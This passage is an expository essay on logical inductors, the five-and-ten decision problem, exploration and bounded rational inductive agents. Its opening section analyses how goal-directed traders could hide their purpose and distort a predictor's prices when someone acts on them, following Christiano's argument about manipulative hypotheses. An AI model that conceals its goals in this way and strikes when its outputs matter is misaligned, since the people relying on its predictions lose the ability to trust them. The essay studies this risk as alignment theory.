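However, the definition allows a trader to pursue goals. Every efficient program that writes out valid strategies is on LIA's list, including programs that form plans and compare their consequences. A program can take a trillion steps every day and still count as efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time, as long as the number of steps does not grow too fast. A planning program of this kind would be an unusual agent, because its only input is the number of the day and it can respond to prices only through the formula it writes.

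A similar possibility has caused concern about Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2016. The predictor has no goals, but some of the short programs it uses as hypotheses may simulate whole worlds, and intelligent beings with goals could arise in some of them. Those beings might work out that somebody's predictor gives weight to what their world outputs. They would then have a reason to output accurate predictions, which would preserve that weight, until a false one served their purposes.

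The dispute is mostly about how much weight the predictor would give to hypotheses that simulate a world where planning beings try to influence its predictions. A program that simulates a world must also specify where in it to read the predictions, which makes the program longer and lowers its weight. But the honest hypothesis, which simulates our own world, also has to specify where the data come from. Christiano replies that planning beings could concentrate on the predictions most worth influencing, so their programs would need less extra description. Experiments can't settle the dispute because nobody can run the predictor.

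Some of this applies to LIA. Its traders also include goal-directed programs, and a trader can hide its purpose even more easily than one of Solomonoff's hypotheses can, because it can place no orders for a million days and still have its whole budget, while a hypothesis must keep predicting the data well to keep its weight. But a trader that simulates a world has to finish each day's work in polynomial time, while Solomonoff's programs have no time limit.

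The amount of harm a trader can do is limited, whatever its goal. Recall the optimist and the pessimist, whose weighted orders cancelled at a price of 70 cents. Add a trader with a weight of 1/8 and a budget of $1. It wants prices to be high, and has worked out that it should order one share whatever the price. The combined order becomes

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) + ⅛ = 0.65 − 0.75p,

so the price rises to about 87 cents. If the deductive process refutes the sentence the next day, the new trader has lost 87 cents. When the same three trade in a similar sentence, the new trader can risk only its remaining 13 cents, and the price is about 73 cents. If that sentence is also false, the trader has no money left and the price returns to 70 cents. Had both sentences been true, the trader would have made money, even though it never tried to predict anything.

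A trader with a goal can also earn money by predicting well and later spend it on distorting prices, but LIA caps each trader's gains, which limits how much the trader can spend. All the theorems about logical inductors still hold, because their proofs don't depend on why traders place their orders.

The cap limits the size of the distortion, but not when it happens. A trader could bet all its money on the one day when somebody was going to act on the price. The criterion doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees very little about any single day. So this part of the worry about Solomonoff's predictor also applies to a reasoner that runs for a limited time. How serious it is depends on how early such traders come in the list and how much money other traders could bet against them, and the 2016 paper doesn't settle either question.

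The objection that the goals have moved inside the predictor has some force against LIA, which runs the trading programs, but much less against the criterion, which requires only that none of them be able to exploit the market.

### Whether prices are beliefs

Preferences could also come back in through the definition of belief. Ramsey defined a degree of belief by its role in choice. Maher defends a version of this view, on which probabilities and utilities are a device for interpreting a person's preferences. He starts from theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, with essentially one set of coherent probabilities. If having a degree of belief means having such preferences, a system that never chooses has no beliefs, so LIA's prices are not degrees of belief.

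Christensen thinks this definition mistakes one effect of belief for belief itself. Confidence that an intruder is in the house makes people afraid, and confidence in a medicine can improve a patient's health through the placebo effect. Neither effect involves a choice between options. He also cites Lyle Zynda's result that the same preferences fit a second, incoherent set of beliefs if one combines beliefs and utilities by a different rule, so preferences alone do not determine which beliefs a person has. Christensen concludes that a being could have degrees of belief about the world without having any preferences.

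His examples are less helpful for LIA, which has no fears and no health to improve, so only the connections to evidence and to other beliefs are left. LIA's prices respond to the sentences that the deductive process lists, and they come to respect the logical relations among those sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues rely on connections of this kind when they justify calling prices probabilities. They do so because the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution over all the ways of completing the theory, and they do not appeal to any bet the reasoner would accept. Someone who shares Ramsey's definition will find this insufficient, but that disagreement is about the word "belief" and doesn't change the criterion.

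The remaining choices in the definition reflect its writers' view of what good prediction is. Efficient programs set the standard, any finite total of errors is acceptable, and a reasoner must learn every pattern that an efficient program can bet on, however trivial. Someone who wanted accurate answers to a few urgent questions might reasonably choose differently. A reasoner can satisfy the definition without sharing its writers' view or having any preference about how the world turns out. The order of LIA's traders may favour some questions over others, but that order is part of the algorithm and not of the criterion.

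## Giving a logical inductor a decision to make

Logical inductor decision theory turns a logical inductor into an agent by adding a utility function. The inductor estimates the expected utility of each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Scott Garrabrant, the first author of the 2016 paper, showed that such an agent can choose a $5 bill over a $10 bill every day forever, even though its utility function counts only money and the inductor's prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

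### Expected values of logical quantities

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, which are true or false, but a utility is a number. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the two with logically uncertain variables. Each is a formula that provably holds for exactly one number, though the reasoner may not yet know which. One example is the quantity that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise. Another is the output of a program that nobody has finished running.

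For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is an average of n prices:

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)].

Suppose that on day 10 the inductor gives X a 50% chance of being 0.5 and a 50% chance of being 1. It prices the five sentences from "X > 0" to "X > 0.4" at $1 and the five from "X > 0.5" to "X > 0.9" at 50 cents. The average price is 75 cents, which matches the expected value of X, 0.75.

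The textbook method, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, can fail when prices are incoherent. An inductor that hadn't yet learned that X has only one value might put a price of 50 cents on each of ten sentences placing X in a different tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the lower end of each tenth by 0.5 and adding gives 2.25, though X can't exceed 1. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that expected values defined this way converge and, in the long run, add up as expected values should.

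A decision also needs conditional estimates, such as the utility to expect if the agent takes the $10. The conditional price of φ given ψ is

P_n(φ given ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

and putting conditional prices into the formula for E_n gives a conditional expected value. Two conventions complete the definition. Early prices may be inconsistent, such as 12 cents for "φ and ψ" and 1 cent for ψ, which would make the conditional price 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They also set it to 1 whenever ψ has a price of zero. Conditional prices seem a safe basis for decisions, since they form a logical inductor themselves, over the original theory with ψ added.

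### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Let A_n be the amount it takes on day n, and let its utility be U_n = A_n/10, so the $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. The agent follows one rule:

take $5 if E_n(U_n given A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n given A_n = 10), and otherwise take $10.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that makes this agent take the $5 forever. He builds it much like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader bets on what would happen if the agent took the $10, and it neither gains nor loses money on those bets if the agent takes the $5.

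A trader can make a bet of this kind with ordinary shares. Suppose "A_n = 10" costs 2 cents and "A_n = 10 and U_n > 0.5" costs 1.8 cents, so the conditional price of "U_n > 0.5" is 90 cents. A trader who thinks this is too high sells one share of the longer sentence for 1.8 cents and uses the money to buy 0.9 shares of the shorter one. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10 and U_n is above 0.5, the trader owes $1 and receives 90 cents, for a loss of 10 cents. If the agent takes the $10 and U_n is 0.5 or less, the trader gains 90 cents.

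Suppose the rich trader is willing to lose up to $99 a day on the claim that taking the $10 would give a utility of 0. All the other traders together are willing to lose up to $1 on the true claim that it would give a utility of 1. At a conditional price of p dollars, the rich trader can therefore sell up to 99/(1 − p) shares, and the others can buy up to 1/p. These limits both equal 100 shares when p = 0.01, so the agent's estimate for the $10 is 0.01. The rich trader bets correctly about the $5, so the estimate for that is 0.5, and the agent takes the $5.

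The next day the deductive process lists "A_n = 5". (If the calculation takes longer, the trader can use the same trick on days that are further apart.) No bet on the $10 wins or loses money, so the rich trader still has its $99 and the others still have their $1. The prices therefore come out the same, and the agent takes the $5 again. If it took the $10 even once, the rich trader would lose $99 to the others, and the estimate for the $10 would be correct from then on. But the agent never takes the $10, because the estimate is low.

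The criterion permits this because the prices of the individual sentences are nearly right. "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" are both false every day, and both have prices close to zero, but the ratio of their prices is 0.01 when it should be 1. Traders could keep profiting by selling "A_n = 10" if its price stayed at 2 cents. But if the price falls fast enough, for example by half each day, their total profit stays below a fixed sum. The price must stay above zero, because the convention for zero prices would otherwise give the $10 an estimate of 1, and the agent would take it.

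The rich trader is a worst case. Garrabrant's construction shows that the criterion doesn't guarantee sensible choices, but not how often inductors with a more ordinary distribution of money would choose badly. A commenter on his essay defended the method, arguing that researchers have to consider adversarial traders because nobody can analyse the behaviour of logical inductors very precisely.

Another commenter found an easy fix for this case. "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a short proof, so an inductor whose prices always respected Boolean logic and everything proved so far would have to give the two sentences the same price, making their ratio exactly 1. But this works only when the agent can prove what each action leads to, and Garrabrant was interested in agents that have to learn the results of their actions from experience.

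### Impossible questions

Reasoning by proof alone has a similar fault. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof, so it takes the $5.

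The reason is Löb's theorem (1955), which says that if a theory can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The claim about the $5 would then be true, and so would the claim about the $10, because in logic "if the agent takes the $10, then …" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent's own theory can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

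The agent is a fixed program, so on a day when it takes the $5, "A_n = 10" is a false mathematical statement, like a wrong answer to a sum. A question about what would follow from something mathematically impossible is called a counterpossible question. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician would have said that if the theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unusual, non-modular kind. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, you can logically derive anything from its being false, including 1 = 2. The 1993 answer seems more reasonable.

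Garrabrant and colleagues expect an inductor to have sensible conditional beliefs while a conjecture ψ is still open, but they haven't proved it and list it as an open problem. Their theorem about conditional prices doesn't help, because once the deductive process refutes ψ, no plausible world makes ψ true, and any prices satisfy the criterion over a theory that includes ψ. They point out that this matters for decisions because a deterministic agent comparing three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each one, and two of those actions are impossible for it to take.

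A perfect Bayesian that knows its own program has a worse version of the same problem. Because it is logically omniscient, it is certain of what it will do, so it gives every other action probability 0, and the conditional probability given such an action is undefined (0/0). A logical inductor is still uncertain on the day of the decision, so its conditional probabilities are defined, but they can stay wrong forever.

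An agent can be uncertain about what it will do and still make unreasonable estimates. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the path on the left. It thinks it would probably go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that malfunction would have many other bad consequences. So it expects bad results from going right and goes left. Its estimate correctly predicts what would happen in those rare cases, but it's a bad guide to whether the path on the right is better.

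### Random exploration and its costs

The natural fix is to make the agent test every action. Suppose that on 1% of days, chosen at random, it takes the $10 regardless of the estimates, and on another 1% it takes the $5. The rich trader then loses its $99 after about a hundred days on average, and the estimate for the $10 becomes accurate. Garrabrant says that an agent that explores in this way settles on taking the $10, except on a proportion of days no larger than the exploration rate.

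The inductor must not be able to predict which days are random. If it could, the rich trader would skip those days and distort the estimates on all the others. A deterministic agent can use pseudorandom numbers, which a program can generate but no efficient trader can predict.

Exploration is risky for an agent that makes many different decisions. If it explores 1% of the time, it will choose about 10,000 of every million actions regardless of their merits, and one of them could be disastrous. In a discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant notes that the agent will sometimes explore by taking an action it can't undo, such as shutting itself off.

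The agent would lose less to exploration if it explored less often over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which presents another of Garrabrant's ideas, explains why the rate can't fall too fast. The expected number of tests has to be infinite, or a trader with enough money can still have some left after the last one. If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on day n, the chance that it explores at all after day 10 is about one in a thousand. With probability 1/n, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million days and never stops entirely, though the proportion of random days falls to zero.

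Even that schedule can fail if a trader distorts the estimates only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The chances of exploring on those days add up to only 0.11, so there is an 89% chance that the agent never tests the trader's claims. The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often on every series of days that is simple enough for a trader to pick out. More complicated schedules can do this while keeping the overall proportion of random days at zero.

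Exploration may also mislead an agent, because doing something at random can have different results from doing it as a matter of habit. Demski and Garrabrant describe a candidate for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the candidate's program and wants somebody who wouldn't steal. The interviewer may fail to foresee a theft that happens only by random exploration, so stealing looks profitable whenever the candidate tries it. A candidate that therefore made stealing its normal policy would not get the job.

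Garrabrant gives a version of five-and-ten with the same difficulty, in which the agent gets a much larger reward if the inductor predicts that the agent will take the $5. Suppose, for example, that the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the price of "A_n = 5" on day n. If it nearly always takes the $5, the price is about 99 cents and it receives about $104 a day. On the rare days when it explores and takes the $10, the inductor hasn't predicted this, so the price is still 99 cents and the agent receives $109. The agent learns that taking the $10 pays $5 more and switches. The price of "A_n = 5" then falls to about 1 cent, and the agent receives about $11 a day.

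This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a smaller sum, except that here the predictor knows no more than the agent. Garrabrant argues that such agents will also learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do) against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy them. An agent's random defections don't affect the opponent's predictions, so they look profitable to the agent, and the opponent gradually learns to expect defection.

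### The same fault in decision markets

In Arbital's example of a failing chief executive, investors had no way to profit from correcting the board's mistake. A decision market is meant to give them a way. The board opens two markets in the company's shares. Trades in one stand only if the board fires the chief executive, and trades in the other stand only if it doesn't. The board then takes the action whose market has the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing countries this way, in a system he calls futarchy.

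Logical inductor decision theory is a decision market inside one agent, and a real market can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shares would be worth $120 if the board fired the chief executive and $100 if it didn't. A wealthy friend of the chief executive sells shares in the "fired" market until the price there is $90. The board therefore keeps the chief executive and cancels every trade in the "fired" market. The friend loses only the use of the money for a while and can do the same next year.

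Other investors can see that a $120 share is on sale for $90. But if they think there is only a 1% chance that the board will act, their expected profit is 30 cents a share. They can make the full profit if together they have enough money to push the price above $100, because then the board fires the chief executive and their trades stand. If they don't, their trades are cancelled, so they earn nothing for being right and have no more money to trade with next time. The board could settle some of the bets by choosing at random on 1% of occasions, but few companies would be willing to fire a chief executive at random.

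A problem similar to the cosmic ray arises here. If everyone knows that the board would fire the chief executive only after discovering a fraud, the price in the "fired" market will be low because of the fraud, even if firing the chief executive would help the company.

### Decisions that depend on what you might have known

Garrabrant's other obstacle would remain even if the agent had perfect estimates for every action. Suppose again that the agent chooses between $5 and $10. The agent knows the value of a random bit b, but a very powerful predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

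The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1. It yields $5 in the first case and $110 in the second, an average of $57.50, while always taking the $10 yields only $10. But the agent decides after it learns b. If b is 0, it can't get the $100, so the $10 is better. If b is 1, the $100 depends on what the agent would have done in the other case, which its present action doesn't affect, so the $10 is better again. Exploration confirms both conclusions. The agent therefore takes the $10 nearly every time, and because the predictor expects this, the agent doesn't get the $100.

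An agent that had not yet learned b would want to commit to taking the $5 if b turned out to be 0. It would therefore prefer to run a different decision procedure, and Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability. Similar problems come up in practice, because keeping a secret often means behaving as you would if you had nothing to hide. If a poker player bets heavily only with good cards, for example, opponents soon stop betting against them.

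Updateless decision theory is a known solution for a Bayesian agent. The agent uses its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned anything, to choose the best overall policy. Here it would give each value of b a probability of ½ and take the $5 when b is 0, because that policy has an expected payoff of $57.50 rather than $10.

A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its prices on day n do not come from updating one original probability distribution and its prices on day 1 may be nonsense. This problem is worst when the agent's secret is the result of a calculation. Suppose b is the parity of a distant digit of pi and the agent has worked it out. To choose a policy, it would have to consider what would have followed from the opposite result, even though that result is logically impossible, and set aside everything else it had inferred from the digit. Demski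 and Garrabrant add that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas a limited agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an effort to get around this. Each agent has one part that derives logical facts and another that chooses a policy. The policy accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which logical theory it is in, but that is not the same as uncertainty about computations. The agent can return to being unsure which axioms govern the facts it receives, but this doesn't make a digit of pi uncertain again, because every theory strong enough to do arithmetic gives the same digit.

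### Attempts to repair the estimates

Most proposals for the five-and-ten problem try to get the benefit of exploration without its drawbacks. One commenter on Garrabrant's essay suggested adding traders whose bets would keep the price of every action above some minimum, so that the rich trader would always be betting on something that might happen. The reply was that a high price doesn't make the event happen. The rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10.

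Garrabrant describes a more promising idea in the 2018 discussion. If an agent has a source of random numbers and can simulate worlds in which the numbers came out differently, it can learn from the simulated worlds where it explores while almost never exploring in reality. But this assumes that the rest of the world doesn't also learn from those simulations. For example, an interviewer who could run the simulations might refuse to hire a guard who stole in one of them.

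In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen changes the inductor so that its traders receive a possible action as an input along with the day number. The market then produces a separate list of prices for each action. The agent calculates its expected utility from each list and takes the action whose expected utility is highest. The calculation uses no prices for unlikely events, so the agent never has to divide one tiny number by another. After the agent acts, the algorithm scores each trader on its predictions for that action.

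The scheme doesn't score predictions for actions the agent doesn't take, so the rich trader can still survive. The trader predicts a utility of 0.5 when its input is the $5 and 0 when its input is the $10. The agent takes the $5, the first prediction is accurate, and nothing tests the second. A trader that predicts well for the $5 may also predict well for the $10, because one program produces both predictions, but the scheme doesn't require this. Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline.

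Asymptotic decision theory, written up in September 2018, was another attempt. A follow-up a month later claimed that it does well when evidential and causal decision theory agree. Evidential decision theory values an action by what you should expect given that you take it, and causal decision theory values it by what it brings about. They disagree in Newcomb's problem and similar cases with a good predictor, the same cases where exploration misleads. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals and updatelessness about logic as open problems.

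*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later essay that its writer describes as a snapshot of work in progress, defends the conditional estimates. It says that a bookie can make a Dutch book against any agent whose estimate of what would happen if it acted differs from its conditional estimate. We can expect this because a bet about what an action would lead to can be settled only if the agent takes the action, which also settles the conditional bet in the same way. An agent that prices the two bets differently will buy one at the higher price and sell the other at the lower price.

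This supports the formula that logical inductor decision theory uses, but it doesn't help with the $10 bill. Both bets are void if the agent never takes the $10, so the bookie can't profit from an estimate of 0.01. The writer also accepts that agents that follow the formula behave foolishly in the Troll Bridge problem. In that problem, a troll will blow up a bridge only if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent could cross safely but refuses to.

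### Whether the agent simply prefers the $5

Under a 2026 proposal, the agent who takes the $5 hasn't failed. The proposal treats the order of LIA's traders, which gives those near the top of the list more influence on prices, as a built-in preference. If this order makes the agent take the $5 every day, then on this view the agent strongly prefers the $5, and a utility function that ranks the $10 higher describes the agent badly. Someone who wants an agent that takes the $10 can reorder the traders.

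Some of this is right. Coherence doesn't determine what an agent should want, as Yudkowsky's pizza example showed, and always taking the smaller bill doesn't by itself make an agent vulnerable to a money pump. The order of the traders can also determine which bill an agent takes, which the criterion leaves open. Two agents can have the same utility function and the same rule for choosing, and use inductors that both satisfy the criterion, yet one takes $5 forever and the other takes $10.

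But changing the payoffs shows that the agent doesn't want the $5 for its own sake. Suppose the $5 bill becomes worthless. The estimate for taking it falls towards 0, and once it is below 0.01 the agent takes the $10. The rich trader loses its $99, and the estimate for the $10 rises to about 1. If the $5 bill then regains its value, the agent keeps taking the $10. The utility function and the order of the traders haven't changed; the agent has only learned what the $10 is worth. A real preference for the $5 would have survived that discovery, so a false estimate better explains the agent's earlier habit.

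The proposal can be defended against the objection that it looks only at behaviour. It treats preferences as a concept for predicting what an agent will do, so the only preferences an agent has are those that show in its choices. If such a preference led to errors in the inductor's own predictions, some wealthy trader would be pushing for the $10 and might eventually win. In Garrabrant's example, however, bets on the $10 never pay. The correct traders therefore can't become wealthy, and the inductor makes no errors that cost anyone money, so the pressure to change doesn't build up, regardless of what the agent wants.

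The answer also makes it impossible to choose badly. If an agent prefers whatever it reliably does, then a chess player who loses every game prefers to lose, and no strategy could be inefficient by the agent's own preferences. This agent's program contains a utility function, calculates expected values from it and acts on the result, so it is natural to read that function as describing what the agent wants. By that standard, the agent makes a clear mistake every day, because it gets a utility of five when it could get ten.

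An inductor's prices can be unexploitable and still be a poor basis for choice, because the criterion doesn't constrain estimates that the agent never tests. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) places a requirement on the choices themselves.

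## A criterion of the same kind for choice

Logical inductor decision theory fails on the $10 bill because nobody settles a bet about an action the agent never takes. The theory of bounded inductive rationality evaluates a rule for choosing by what the rule promises and what the agent receives when it follows the rule, so it doesn't need a value for actions the agent never takes. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets this standard a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

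### Promises and rewards

Each day t, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The options can differ from day to day and can depend on what the agent chose before. The agent tries only to get the highest reward today, even if that lowers later rewards. The theory does not define what reward the agent would have received from an option it did not choose.

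The agent also states an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option each day and promises a reward, as in "take the $10 and receive 1". The standard is relative to a list of hypotheses, usually all the programs that run within some time limit.

A BRIA must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, so as T grows, the average

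(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

must eventually stay below every positive number. An agent that always estimates 0 satisfies this without choosing well.

It must also cover every hypothesis on the list. A hypothesis outpromises the agent on a day when its promise p_t is higher than e_t. If this happens on only finitely many days, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. Otherwise the agent must test it, which means taking the option it recommends on some set of days M. The hypothesis's record on those tests is

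l_T = Σ (r_t − p_t), summed over the days t in M up to day T.

On the days when the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must fall towards minus infinity. So the agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis's higher promises only if the rewards from following it have fallen short of what it promised by a total that grows without limit.

Both conditions are needed. An agent that estimated 1 every day would never be outpromised, but it would overestimate unless it actually received 1. An agent that estimated 0 every day would have to test almost every hypothesis on the list.

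### Five dollars or ten, again

Suppose, as before, that the $5 bill gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 bill a reward of 1, and that an agent takes the $5 every day. Its estimates can't average more than 0.5 in the long run, so the hypothesis "take the $10 and receive 1" outpromises it infinitely often. To cover this hypothesis, the agent needs tests on which the record falls without limit. But a test requires taking the $10, which gives exactly the promised reward, so the record stays at zero whether or not the agent runs any tests. The agent therefore doesn't cover the hypothesis and is not a BRIA.

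The same argument rules out taking the $5 on a fixed share of days, such as 1%, because the agent's average reward would stay below 1. A BRIA can still take the $5 infinitely often, as long as the proportion of such days shrinks to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA with a daily auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. After each day n, the ith hypothesis on the list also receives a free allowance, for example 1/(n × i²).

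Suppose a list has two hypotheses that both start with a balance of zero. Hypothesis 1 recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, and hypothesis 2 recommends the $10 and promises 1. On day 1 both bid zero, and suppose hypothesis 1 wins the tie. It receives 0.5 and an allowance of 1, so from then on it can afford its full bid of 0.5. Hypothesis 2 receives only its allowance, which raises its balance to 0.25, 0.375, 0.458 and 0.521 after days 1 to 4. On day 5 it bids 0.521 and wins. The agent takes the $10, and hypothesis 2 receives 1, which is enough to bid 1 on day 6 and every day after.

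A wealthy hypothesis that recommends the $5 can delay this but can't prevent it. Unlike the rich trader in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, it can't bet against the $10, and it has to win the auction for the agent to take the $5. Once hypothesis 2 can afford to bid 1, the wealthy hypothesis must also bid 1 and win the tie, and it gets back only 0.5. If it has a balance of 99, it runs out of money after about 200 such days, and its allowance then lets it interfere only at ever longer intervals.

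### Why the auction works, and how slowly

Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards, and leaves as winning bids. Since no hypothesis can bid more than it has, total winning bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowances. In the example, the allowances for all hypotheses add up to about 1.64/n on day n, or about 24 over the first million days. The agent's average overestimate over those days is therefore at most 0.000024.

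The same accounts show that the agent covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid and still loses the auction, its balance must be smaller than its promise, and so less than 1. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis receives an unlimited total in allowances, yet its balance is below 1 infinitely often. It must have lost the rest on days when the agent followed it.

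The allowances are a budget for testing hypotheses. The allowances for each hypothesis must add up to infinity, because a good one might have bad luck on its first hundred tests, but the average allowance per day must shrink to zero. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that how fast a BRIA learns depends on how soon it gives money to the right hypothesis and how much it gives to the others.

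Under the example schedule, the tenth hypothesis collects only about 0.14 in a million days. If the agent already has a reliable option worth 0.5, the tenth hypothesis can't outbid it for about 3 × 10^21 days, even if it recommends an option worth 1. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets both requirements, and it would let the tenth hypothesis outbid the reliable option after about 660 days. But the bound on total overestimation in the first million days would rise from 24 to about 3,300. Like the logical induction criterion, the BRIA criterion doesn't guarantee any result by a particular day.

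Running the auction adds little computation, however. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly, because it only has to run the active hypotheses and find the largest bid. Except in trivial cases, the agent can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. If it did, some hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. That promise would exceed the agent's estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, but the agent would never test the hypothesis because it would never choose the recommended option. A logical inductor similarly needs more computing time than its traders.

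### What such agents learn

The simplest theorem concerns options with a guaranteed reward. Suppose that each day an efficient program can identify an option and calculate a number L_t such that taking the option gives a reward of at least L_t. Then, in the long run, the average reward of a BRIA that covers all efficiently computable hypotheses is at least the average of L_t. The five-and-ten problem is a special case, as is a money pump in which one option is always to walk away. The pump can exploit a BRIA any finite number of times, but in the long run the BRIA does at least as well on average as if it had walked away.

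The theorem also covers a problem that a logically omniscient agent can't handle. Option A pays ½. Option B pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses A on this problem, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that always knew what each option was worth and took the better one would contradict itself, because B is worth more than A only if the agent chooses A. A BRIA learns from the rewards it receives, not from what B would have paid when it took A. It gets 0 whenever it takes B, and the hypothesis "take A and receive ½" is always correct, so it learns to take A on all but a vanishing share of days.

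Other theorems cover lotteries. If an option's rewards are independent random draws, and efficient programs can identify the option and calculate the mean of each draw, then with probability 1 a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. A similar result holds for rewards that only look random. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses each day between a known sum x_t and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi.

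The hypothesis "take the sum and receive x_t" always yields the promised reward, so the agent's estimate can be below x_t on only finitely many days. The hypothesis "take the digit and receive 0.49" gains a hundredth per test on average if the digits look random, so its record rises, and the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above. Hypotheses with promised rewards of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this lower bound towards ½. The agent's estimates therefore have to approach or exceed the larger of x_t and ½. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, its average reward must in the long run be at least as high as its average estimate. If x_t alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the agent must average at least 0.55 in the long run. If it can't predict the digits, it must take the digit when x_t is 0.4 and the sum when x_t is 0.6 to achieve this.

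This result depends on the digits looking random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, which have slightly less computing time. The agent decides when to run the tests, so if it could foresee the digits, it could test the second hypothesis only on days when the digit was 0, and then reject it for its terrible record. The theorem therefore requires that no method available to the agent can pick out in advance a series of days on which the average digit differs from ½.

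Promises let the agent compare policies that it tests on different days. Suppose that on odd days the agent can choose a reward of 0.1 or 0.4, and on even days 0.6 or 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number, and another takes the smallest number above ½ if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on odd days and the second on even days, the first earns 0.4 a day and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. When hypotheses also make promises, the one that takes the larger number can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days, and the agent gets the promised reward whenever it tests that hypothesis. Without promises, the agent would have to assign the tests at random, as in a medical trial.

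A more common standard for repeated choice, also based on random choice, is low regret. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by following the best adviser on its list, holding the rewards of all the options fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this standard with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let q be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays ¼ + q/2, and option 2 always pays q/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 offered 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but receives only 0.25, so minimising regret leads to the lower reward.

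A BRIA that chooses without randomising learns to take option 1, because doing so reliably yields a reward of 0.75. Philosophers who favour causal decision theory would reject that choice, since option 2 yields more whatever the agent's probability was. In such cases BRIAs generally choose in line with evidential decision theory.

### Two agents in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, each faces a decision problem whose rewards depend on the other's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting, so any BRIA whose list includes the simplest hypotheses will average at least that much. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a near converse. If a pattern of play gives each player more than it can guarantee itself by a fixed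 move, then for any lists of hypotheses there are BRIAs whose play converges to something arbitrarily close to that pattern.

Stable cooperation is one such pattern, and the proof shows how the agents reach it. Both estimate 0.5 and cooperate on most days. On rare days that they coordinate, one runs tests while the other defects. Defecting would earn 1 on an ordinary day, but the agent tests the hypothesis "defect and receive 0.9" only on days when defecting earns 0.2. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.7, so the agent can go on rejecting it forever.

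This is a strength if one wants a theory that permits cooperation between agents who each care only about today's reward. But it arises because the criterion doesn't specify when tests should happen, and it means the criterion predicts little about how two BRIAs will play. The threat of later punishment, which often explains cooperation in theorems about repeated games, can't explain it here because the agents ignore later rewards.

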